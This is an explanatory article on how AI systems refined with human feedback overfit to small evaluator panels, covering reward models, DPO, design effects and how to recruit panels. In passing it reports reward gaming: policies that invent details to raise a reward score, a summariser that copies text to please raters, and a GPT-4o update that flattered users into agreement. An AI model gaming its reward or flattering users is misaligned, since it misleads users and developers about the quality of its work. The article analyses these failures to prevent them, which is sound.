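# Overfitting to small evaluator panels when refining AI systems with human feedback

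## What it means to overfit to a panel of evaluators

Developers refine language models and other AI systems by asking people to judge the outputs, training the system on those judgments, and repeating the process with the improved system. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An evaluator is a person who judges outputs, and a panel is the set of evaluators whose judgments are used in a round of training or testing. The panel stands in for a target population, the people whose judgments the system ought to satisfy, and is generally far smaller. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT and, to save money, had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

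Panel overfitting occurs when the training panel sees an improvement in the system that does not fully carry over to the target population. Everyone on the panel may honestly agree that the system has improved, while other people who read the same outputs see a smaller improvement, none, or a decline.

### One refinement cycle

Suppose a company is building a writing assistant for the general public and hires five editors from the same newspaper to tune it. The AI system being refined, here the assistant, is usually called the policy. By this stage the company will normally have trained it on examples of good answers, so it already writes passable drafts.

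The company gives the policy a prompt, such as a request for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the policy writes two drafts. One of the editors reads both and picks the better one. The prompt with its two drafts is an item, and the editor's choice is a label. Developers ask for choices rather than marks out of ten partly because people struggle to assign consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

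Five editors cannot read the millions of drafts that training may require, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The standard link between these numbers and the editors' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that an evaluator prefers output $A$ to output $B$ is

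$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own.

To fit the reward model, the company adjusts its parameters to make the labels as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the draft that the editor chose and $y_l$ for the one the editor rejected, the training loss is the average over all labels of

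$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

That label adds about 0.31 to the loss if the model gave the chosen draft a 73% chance, and about 1.31 if it gave the draft a 27% chance. The formula does not record which editor supplied the label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the model in this form assumes all evaluators share one preference mechanism. They warn that ignoring differences between evaluators can bias the reward estimates and leave the policy poorly aligned with the intended population.

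The company then trains the policy to write drafts that the reward model scores highly, commonly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, which changes the policy in small steps. It does not maximise the reward alone. The usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy drifts. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen labels on outputs like those of the starting model, and its scores for very different text are guesswork. It also stops the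 policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The company can then collect labels on the new policy's drafts, fit a new reward model and optimise again. Ziegler and colleagues first tried to do all of this at once, collecting fresh labels while the policy trained. They found it hard to maintain label quality, because by the time they identified a poor evaluator, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead.

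There is a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

in which $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

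The last term is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one draft from that of another. What remains is a difference of log-ratios that can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. The company can therefore train the policy directly on the editors' labels with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

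and never build a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler and cheaper to run. It learns from the same labels under the same assumption about evaluators, so it offers no protection against the habits of five editors.

### Three different failures

The writing assistant can go wrong in at least three ways, and people often call all of them overfitting.

The most familiar form of overfitting is memorising the training items. For the boiler letter, the editors chose the draft that opened with the date of the breakdown, and a large reward model can store that fact without learning anything about letters in general. It then predicts the editors' training labels almost perfectly but does little better than chance on a new letter, such as one to a bank. The standard remedy in machine learning is to keep some prompts out of training, have the editors label those too,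 and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets.

To get more out of each reading, OpenAI asked the evaluators for InstructGPT to rank between four and nine outputs for one prompt. A ranking of $K$ outputs yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. Those 36 are far from independent pieces of evidence, since they come from one person reading one prompt, and every output appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because it was in effect trained on each output up to eight times. They then processed all the comparisons from a prompt as one training example, with the loss averaged over them. This stopped the overfitting, and accuracy on held-out validation data improved a good deal. Training also took less computation, because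 the model had to process each output only once.

The number of comparisons overstated how much information the evaluators had given the model. The same problem can arise with people instead of prompts, since ten thousand labels from five editors still reflect the views of only five people. InstructGPT's validation data could not have revealed this second problem. The researchers split the prompts by customer account, so that no customer in the training data also appeared in the validation data, but they did not split the contractors who labelled the data in the same way.

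Overoptimisation is a different fault, which means pushing a policy so far towards a reward model's score that true quality stops rising or falls. Suppose the reward model has correctly learned that the editors like concrete detail. Under strong optimisation the assistant begins to invent details, such as a serial number and two witnesses in the boiler letter. The score keeps rising, but the editors would strongly disapprove. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the rise and fall of true quality using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation more narrowly, as only the stretch where more reward means strictly less quality, and notes that the same inverted U appears in direct methods that have no separate reward model.

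Testing on new prompts does not reliably reveal overoptimisation if the reward model's score is the only check. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the policy really does improve at the proxy, even on validation data, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. His example from production is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT agree with nearly anything and which OpenAI withdrew within days. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users who tried the update in live comparisons preferred it, though expert testers thought it felt off. A small panel was hardly the cause, since the clicks came from ChatGPT's own users, and adding more people does not fix a bad measure.

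Showing the final drafts to the editors can reveal ordinary overoptimisation, but it won't reveal panel overfitting. In this case, the reward model has generalised well to new prompts, the policy has not learned to exploit it with nonsense, and the five editors sincerely prefer the new drafts. But the editors all come from one newspaper and like short, dry prose that gets to the point quickly, while the public finds the resulting letters curt.

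One can see why fresh prompts do not help by splitting the editors' average preference into two parts,

$$r_{\text{panel}}(x,y) = r_{\text{target}}(x,y) + b(x,y),$$

where $r_{\text{target}}$ is the reward that would describe the target population and $b$ is the panel's own consistent departure from it. (A single reward for a whole population is a simplification.) Random error, the sort that comes from a tired editor clicking the wrong draft, averages out as labels accumulate. The term $b$ is systematic error and does not average out. It is present in every label the panel gives, whether the prompt is old or new. Take a curt draft and a warm one, and let the public's reward for the curt draft be lower by 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula 38% of the public's choices go to the curt draft. If house style adds 1.5 in its favour, the editors' difference is +1.0 and they choose it 73% of the time.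 An assistant that switches from warm letters to curt ones will then beat its old self in 73% of the editors' comparisons, on any number of new prompts of this kind, while it loses in 62% of the public's.

The usual test is misleading here. It scores reward models against the editors' labels, so a model that has absorbed $b$ scores higher than one that has learned only the public's taste. Using that score to choose among several versions therefore selects for $b$.

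The drift penalty does not separate the two parts either. In the exact solution above, the split reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each draft by $\exp(r_{\text{target}}/\beta)$ and by $\exp(b/\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ moves both factors toward 1, so the company gets less of the editors' house style and less of the improvement it was paying for.

A set of labels samples both prompts and people, and either sample can be too small or unrepresentative. Holding out prompts tests only the sample of prompts. Testing the sample of people requires held-out evaluators, whose labels were not used in training or in choosing between versions. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on a modest scale with InstructGPT, with encouraging results. Most discussions of reward-model error don't cover the choice of evaluators. Lambert relays three sources of error from John Schulman, one of the researchers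 behind the overoptimisation experiments: the reward model cannot represent the preferences exactly, it overfits its training set, or the policy trains too hard against it. All three take the preferences as given, regardless of whose they are. Experiments that use a model in place of human evaluators also leave this question out, because the same model stands in for both the panel and the population.

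The editors may, however, be right. They write for a living, and a company might prefer their standards to the average reader's. In that case $b$ should be measured against good prose as professional editors see it, and much of what looked like error disappears. Some error would remain, because five people from one newspaper don't represent the whole profession. To judge whether a panel has been overfitted, one must first decide whom the system is for. Liu and colleagues regard this as the central statistical difficulty, because before fitting a richer model one has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust compromise. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to their contractors' preferences, and also to their own, since they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions. They did not claim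 that either group was the right source.

The makeup of the target population also matters, because a good average across the whole population can hide poor results for one part of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure for a minority of evaluators.

### The warning from 2019

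Researchers have worried about overfitting to evaluators since they first used human feedback to train large language models. Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, bought their labels from Scale AI and used Scale's evaluators again to judge the finished models. They called this "perilous" because a good result would show only that the reward model and policy had fitted the evaluators' judgments, which might not capture what the researchers cared about. The training also gave the models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

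An example is their own summarising experiment, in which they trained a policy on 60,000 labels to summarise Reddit posts and, separately, news articles. The evaluators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But the policy was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A baseline that just copied the first three sentences beat the human summaries even more often, for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

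The researchers explained the copying in two ways: it is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told evaluators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 and 29 of the copying policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries, so the evaluators had some reason to prefer copying. But accuracy does not explain why they would rank copied text above a competent human summary. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the evaluators were judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted, probably because checking for copied sentences is a fast way to get through the work. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with Scale's evaluators 46% of the time, which is some further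 evidence of a gap.

This shows how a shortcut that many evaluators share can pass through the reward model into the policy and produce a near-perfect score. It does not measure panel overfitting, because no outside readers judged the summaries, and the standard the evaluators failed to meet came from a few researchers, who are themselves a small panel.

### Human panels in 2026

AI systems now supply many of the labels that people once gave, but Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models. A laboratory that buys human comparisons typically gets them from a vendor in weekly batches. Under a small contract of around \$500,000, it might receive data for six weeks, spend the early weeks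 on calibration, and throw away a fair part of the labels from those weeks. People also write training prompts, work on tasks at the edge of what the models can do, and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings in consumer products. The document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 still has a section on crowd workers.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether a given model was refined with feedback from forty people or four thousand.

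## How many evaluators to use

Whether forty evaluators are enough depends mostly on how much people's preferences differ, and much less on how many labels each person gives. Suppose a company collects 10,000 labels to find out how often people prefer the longer of two answers. On average people pick the longer one half the time, but one person picks it 42% of the time and another 61%, and these individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the labels come from five evaluators giving 2,000 each, the standard error of the company's estimate (the typical size of its error) is about 4.5 points. If they come from 200 evaluators giving 50 each, it is about 0.9 points.

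### Where the error comes from

Statisticians handle this by writing each label as a sum of parts. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares language models with human experts at mathematical modelling, uses the standard form for scores that several people give to the same reports:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

In the length example, $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if evaluator $j$ picks the longer answer on item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the overall rate of picking the longer answer in the population. $u_i$ is how far the rate for item $i$ differs from $\mu$, since length suits a request for a packing list better than a request for a phone number. $v_j$ is how far evaluator $j$'s rate differs from $\mu$. The residual $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left, including both accidental clicks and evaluator $j$'s particular reaction to item $i$. One label per evaluator per item is not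 enough to separate those two.

If $k$ evaluators all judge the same $n$ items, the variance of the panel's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nk}.$$

Averaging reduces the variance from each source only when it includes more separate samples of that source. This way of dividing up variance, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, and researchers now also apply it to AI raters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) uses it to estimate how much error would remain after averaging over more models or more wordings of the question.

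The middle term contains $k$ but not $n$. Five people who read a million items still leave $\sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}}/5$ in the average.

The evaluator term counts as error only when the target population is wider than the panel. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its raters as a random sample from a larger set because its conclusions are meant to hold beyond those raters. A company that tunes a public product also needs its results to hold beyond its panel.

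### The design effect

The same result has a more convenient form for planning. Let each evaluator give $m$ labels, each on a different item, so that there are $N$ labels in all. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single label and $\rho$ the correlation between two labels from one evaluator. To get the variance of the sum, add the $N$ variances and then a covariance $\rho\sigma^2$ for every ordered pair of labels that share an evaluator. Each label shares its evaluator with $m-1$ others, so

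$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which reusing the same evaluators inflates the variance. Dividing $N$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

In this setting $\rho$ is the evaluators' share of the total variance. A yes-or-no label with a rate of 50% has variance $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the evaluators contribute $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of that, so $\rho = 0.04$. Even a correlation this small can matter, because the formula multiplies it by the workload.

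| Evaluators | Labels each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 81 | 124 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 21 | 477 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 200 | 9.0 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 3.0 | 3,378 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 7,353 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches a ceiling equal to the number of evaluators divided by $\rho$. For five evaluators, that ceiling is 125. Their first 500 labels give an effective sample size of 101, and the next 9,500 add only 23 to it.

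An analyst who ignores the grouping by evaluator and treats the 10,000 labels as independent will report an uncertainty of about one point either way. The correct 95% interval for five evaluators, using Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom, is about 12 points either way. This is wider than twice the standard error of 4.5 points because the analyst also has to use a sample of only five to estimate how much people vary.

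All of this depends on how much evaluators differ, and on some tasks they seem to differ very little. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) had three raters score code blindly against a fixed rubric, and estimated a variance of 0.0014 between raters and a residual variance of 2.80, which gives a correlation of about 0.0005. With that correlation, the design effect for five people with 2,000 labels each would be only 2. The paper interprets this as a high degree of consistency, which I think goes further than the numbers allow. Three raters are very few for estimating a variance between raters. The model also measures only differences in general strictness, so any disagreement over which programs deserved higher marks is counted in the large residual variance. Still, it is reasonable to expect a smaller $\rho$ when a rubric settles most of the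 judgment than when people say which of two letters they like better.

A company can run a pilot to estimate how much evaluators differ on its own task. In the length example, if 20 evaluators each label 50 items, their observed rates will have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and chance alone would produce about 7. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance gives $12.2^2 - 6.9^2 \approx 10^2$, so the estimated standard deviation between evaluators is about 10 points. The difference in variances can be negative when evaluators are very alike or the pilot is small, in which case the usual practice is to report zero.

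The best panel size also depends on what it costs to bring in another person. Let recruiting and training an evaluator cost $C$ and each label cost $c$. Minimising the variance for a fixed total spend gives

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

With \$100 per evaluator, \$1 per label and $\rho = 0.04$, each person should give about 49 labels. A budget of \$14,900 then pays for 100 evaluators and 4,900 labels, with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the company spends the same money on five evaluators, it gets 14,400 labels, nearly three times as many, but the standard error rises to 4.5 points. The best number of labels per person grows only with the square root of the cost per evaluator, so at \$1,000 per evaluator it is about 155.

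### When a few people do most of the work

The formulas so far assume that everyone gives the same number of labels, which is rarely true. Let $w_j$ be the share of all labels that evaluator $j$ supplies. The evaluator term in the variance becomes $\sigma^2_{\text{evaluator}}\sum_j w_j^2$, so the panel behaves like one with

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

equally busy members. This is the effective number of evaluators. With equal shares it is simply the headcount.

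*WebGPT* (2021) describes an early OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Its data came from 56 contractors, ten from the freelance site Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI, and the top five provided around half of it. If contributions were equal within each group, each of the top five had a share of 0.1 and each of the other 51 had just under 0.01. The squares of these shares sum to $5 \times 0.01 + 51 \times 0.0098^2 \approx 0.055$, so the 56 people count as about $1/0.055 \approx 18$ equal contributors. Any inequality within either group would lower that number. For example, if the top five had shares of 20%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%, it would be about 14.

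The published figure covers both 6,209 demonstrations, in which contractors searched and answered questions themselves, and 21,548 comparisons. Only the comparisons trained the reward model, and they could have been more or less concentrated among a few contractors than the combined figure suggests.

Anthropic's early data was also concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 of the crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed them. If those 20 had equal shares of 4% each, they would add 0.032 to the sum of squares, so the effective number could not have exceeded 31, however many other people supplied the rest. Anthropic then read dialogues by the busiest workers to decide whom to keep, and hired more people through Upwork. Because the pool changed during the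 project, the limit of 31 may not apply to the finished datasets.

The helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons. If the concentration had stayed the same throughout, and if people's taste for length varied as in the example, those comparisons would have estimated the population's rate no more precisely than about 780 independent labels. The comparisons were also grouped by conversation, each of which typically yielded about four from the same person on the same topic.

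If the workload was uneven, the analyst can recover some of the lost precision by averaging each evaluator's labels and then giving every evaluator equal weight. If WebGPT's comparisons were split as just described, the five busiest people would have about 2,150 each and the others about 210 each. In the length example, equal weighting reduces the standard error from 2.4 points to 1.4. The gain is large because 210 labels are enough to measure one person's rate fairly well. It would be smaller if many people had given only two or three labels.

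### More items or more labels per item

After choosing its evaluators, a company must still decide whether to show each item to one of them or several. Let $N$ now be the number of items and $K$ the number of labels per item, so the budget is $N \times K$ labels.

If the aim is to estimate an average over people and prompts, repeating items wastes labels. Suppose that items differ in how much they favour length, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that 200 evaluators give 50 labels each. If the labels cover 10,000 items with one label each, the standard error is 0.9 points. If they cover 500 items with 20 labels each, the standard error rises to 1.2 points, because the item term of the variance is $0.04/500$ instead of $0.04/10{,}000$. The evaluator term is the same in both designs.

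The answer changes if the aim is to find out how opinion divides on each item. Suppose 70% of people prefer draft $A$ on every item, and one model correctly predicts 70% while an overconfident one predicts 90%. We score each model by the average gap between its prediction and the share observed on the item. With one label per item, the observed share is always 0 or 100%, so the correct model is off by 42 points on average and the overconfident one by only 34. The overconfident model scores better, and adding more items of this kind only makes that wrong result more certain. With five labels per item, the correct model has the smaller gap, 17 points against 23, and with 25 labels the gaps are about 7 and 20.

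Several recent studies have tried to quantify this trade-off. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data it takes to show that one model matches people's judgments better than another. No public dataset has enough labels per item to test this directly, so they built a simulator and fitted it to real datasets, including one of 107,620 social media comments that people had scored for toxicity. For each simulated item, it draws an average score and a spread, then generates as many labels as needed. Model A's responses come from the same distribution as the people's, and model B's come from a slightly altered version, so A is better by construction. The researchers measured how much data a significance test needs to detect this difference at the customary 5% level.

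With 1,000 items, Homan and colleagues needed at least 25 labels per item when they scored the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the people's mean. That is at least 25,000 labels, far more than most test sets contain. For many common metrics, five to ten labels per item were not enough. With the total budget fixed, the researchers often did better with fewer items and as many as 100 labels per item.

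The exception was a metric that counts the items on which A matches people more closely than B does. More items worked better for this metric because small changes in an item's average seldom change whether A or B wins it. For example, if A's error is 0.10 in one run and 0.11 in the next while B's stays at 0.12, A wins the item in both runs.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the simulator to categorical labels, such as safe or unsafe, and tested budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item. The table gives the smallest budget needed to distinguish the two models at one level of disturbance, and the best number of labels per item at that budget. Accuracy measures agreement with the majority vote on each item, and total variation compares the full distribution of labels.

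| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 (tweets about work) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
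| Jobs, question 3 (tweets about work) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The results clearly depend on the metric, with one exception in the last row, where evaluators chose from twelve categories. The researchers conclude that 1,000 labels or fewer can be enough with more than ten labels per item and a metric sensitive to the whole distribution.

I would be careful with that conclusion. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per item cover one. Such small test sets work in the simulator because the disturbance to model B has the same strength on every item, so a few items can represent the rest. A real policy may have got better at cover letters and worse at recipes, and eight prompts are too few to show that. When the goal is a narrow confidence interval instead of a significant result, the same simulations give a different answer. For total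 variation, the narrowest intervals at those budgets came with between one and eight labels per item. Pandita and colleagues say they did not check their results on newly collected data because they could not afford to.

Both simulators also treat labels on different items as independent, although in practice the same people judge many items. Pandita and Homan (2026) acknowledge this in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, and also acknowledge that the recommended designs need to be validated on fresh data. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) study the resulting dependence in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

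This study builds new datasets by sampling from a real one with replacement (the bootstrap) rather than from a fitted distribution. DICES suits this because all 123 of its evaluators judged all 350 conversations. The researchers sampled evaluators in two ways. One method kept the same people across every item, and the other picked evaluators afresh for each item, so the data no longer show which labels came from the same person.

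Tracking which evaluator gave each label made it harder to tell the models apart. At 5,000 labels, it raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Tracking had a larger effect when the disturbance was milder. The difference in accuracy then became significant at 25,000 labels when evaluator identity was ignored, but was still not significant at 50,000 when it was tracked.

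The toxicity comments came in batches of 20, with the same evaluators judging a whole batch. When the bootstrap preserved the batches, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 labels, and for mean absolute error from 500 to 1,000. These increases show the design effect in real labels. The fivefold increase for accuracy is a rough estimate because the researchers tried only nine budget sizes. The next sizes below 500 and 2,500 were 250 and 1,000, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 10.

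They also cut the DICES panel from 123 evaluators to five, kept all the conversations, and reran the simulations as if the five were the original dataset. The p-value curves then resembled those for the toxicity data, with clearer gaps between budgets, and the researchers suggest that the small number of evaluators in both datasets may be the reason. This test shows little about the danger of a five-person panel, because the bootstrap gets 100 labels on an item by repeating each person's label about 20 times, and it never compares the five with the other 118. DICES could be used for that comparison by drawing many panels of five and recording how often each reached a different verdict from everyone else.

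Two years earlier, Google researchers had reached the opposite conclusion, recommending one label per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese, mark the errors in translations of 181 documents. Three translators judged each translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the labels. They then checked how often a repeat of a study would rank the translation systems the same way wherever the original had found a significant difference. For both languages, studies with one label on each document were consistently more repeatable than studies with two labels on half as many documents.

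This conflicts less with the simulations than it seems to. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average quality across documents, and the variance formula favours more items for an average. The simulations mostly favour many labels per item when the metric compares a model's responses with how people responded to each item. More items therefore suit someone testing whether the new writing assistant beats the old one in most comparisons, while more labels per item usually suit someone testing whether it can predict which letters will divide readers.

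The translation study also found that having the same person judge every system's version of a document helps a great deal. For German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations freely. This follows from the variance split, since an evaluator who scores both versions brings the same general harshness $v_j$ to both scores, and it drops out of the difference. The usual RLHF labels already have this advantage because one evaluator sees both drafts, but a taste for length or curtness affects the choice between them and does not drop out.

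Riley and colleagues' advice to give every evaluator an equal share of the work is less certain. The German data supported it, but the Chinese data contradicted it, which they attribute to noisy judgments of individual documents. More importantly for panel overfitting, all of the simulated repeats drew on the same six or seven translators for each language. If those translators all disliked some perfectly good phrasing, every repeat would have reproduced that bias, and the ranking would still have looked very stable.

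### What carries over to training

All four of these studies are about testing finished models, and their sample sizes don't carry over to training. A thousand labels may show that one model is better than another, but they are far too few to train a reward model to predict what people want across the whole range of prompts.

There is usually less reason to collect several labels per item for training. A reward model learns from all the items together, so random errors on different items tend to cancel, and it doesn't need an accurate answer on any single one. Homan and colleagues cite 2014 work by Lin, Mausam and Weld, who favoured more items with one label each for training data. This is also common practice. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, *ResponseRank* (2025) took MultiPref, a dataset with four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, and kept one of the four at random.

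They then had to make smaller training sets from it. Picking labels at random would have left very few per person, so they added one evaluator's labels at a time until they had enough. This kept the workloads realistic, but it also means that the panel shrinks along with the data. MultiPref has 227 evaluators, so a tenth of the data chosen this way comes from about 23 people. A curve that shows a reward model improving with more data would also reflect the growing panel.

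Second labels can still be worth buying in training when items have a right answer. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) proposes labelling every image once, then spending the rest of the money where the answer is most uncertain. This procedure could waste money on preferences, because if people are evenly split between two drafts, it would keep buying labels for that pair without ever settling the matter.

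The best labels to buy also depend on price and budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at \$1 with weaker ones at 10 cents, on five yes-or-no tasks with known answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with \$64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above \$1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. The thresholds are specific to those tasks and prices, but they show that the cheapest label is not always the best buy.

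The aim of training can also determine how many evaluators are needed. Some methods train a model to match the share of people who prefer each draft, and one label per comparison can't show how much people disagree. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore use only comparisons with at least two labels.

The evaluator term does carry over from testing. If all 10,000 training items are new but the same five people label them, the reward model learns those five people's taste for length, which is typically 4.5 percentage points away from the population's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a shift from 50% to 54.5% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.18. The exact solution of the training objective then multiplies the odds of the longer draft over the shorter one by $\exp(0.18/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is a factor of six, purely because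 of which five people the company hired. With 200 evaluators, the typical factor is 1.4.

These figures are for a reward model that reproduces the panel's rate exactly and drafts that differ only in length, so a real policy won't follow them closely. They also apply only if the company drew its evaluators at random from the target population, which would not be true of 200 editors hired from one newspaper. But a more varied panel can sometimes make a single reward model worse, because its members disagree more.

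## Whom to put on the panel

Companies can rarely draw evaluators at random from the target population. They choose among people who signed up with a vendor or a freelance site, passed a test and had time for the work. Each of these conditions can make the panel differ from the people the system is for, so a company should describe its target population before it recruits anyone. For the writing assistant, that population might be adults who write to landlords and banks in the countries where the company sells it. For a tool that drafts hospital discharge notes, it would be the doctors who sign the notes and perhaps the patients who read them.

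### How OpenAI chose its contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted evaluators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank outputs, and they scored the candidate's answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. They also asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to identify sensitive speech for, because OpenAI could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria. They made the final choice subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both sensitivity and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the answers.

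Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a demographic survey. Of those who answered, three quarters were under 35, and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). Almost all the prompts were in English, and most came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. The contractors could not see what a customer wanted an answer for. That matters little for a two-sentence summary of an article, but probably much more for a wedding toast.

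OpenAI recruited evaluators through Upwork and Scale AI, which gives some protection against the habits of a single vendor. Adding vendors reduces error in the same way as adding people. In the earlier length example, 200 evaluators left a typical error of 0.9 points. Suppose vendors also differ, with a standard deviation of 5 points, because of how they recruit and train. Two hundred evaluators from one vendor then leave a typical error of about 5.1 points, while 50 from each of four vendors leave about 2.7. Countries and languages work similarly, so a company that sells in six countries but hires evaluators in only one learns nothing about how the other five differ.

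### Bad luck and biased screening

Even a perfectly random panel can mislead if it is small. Suppose 30% of the target population dislikes some trait, say jokes in a business letter, and the company picks five people at random. The chance that nobody on the panel dislikes jokes is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The chance that at least three of the five dislike them, so that the panel votes against jokes, is

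$$10\,(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5\,(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 16\%.$$

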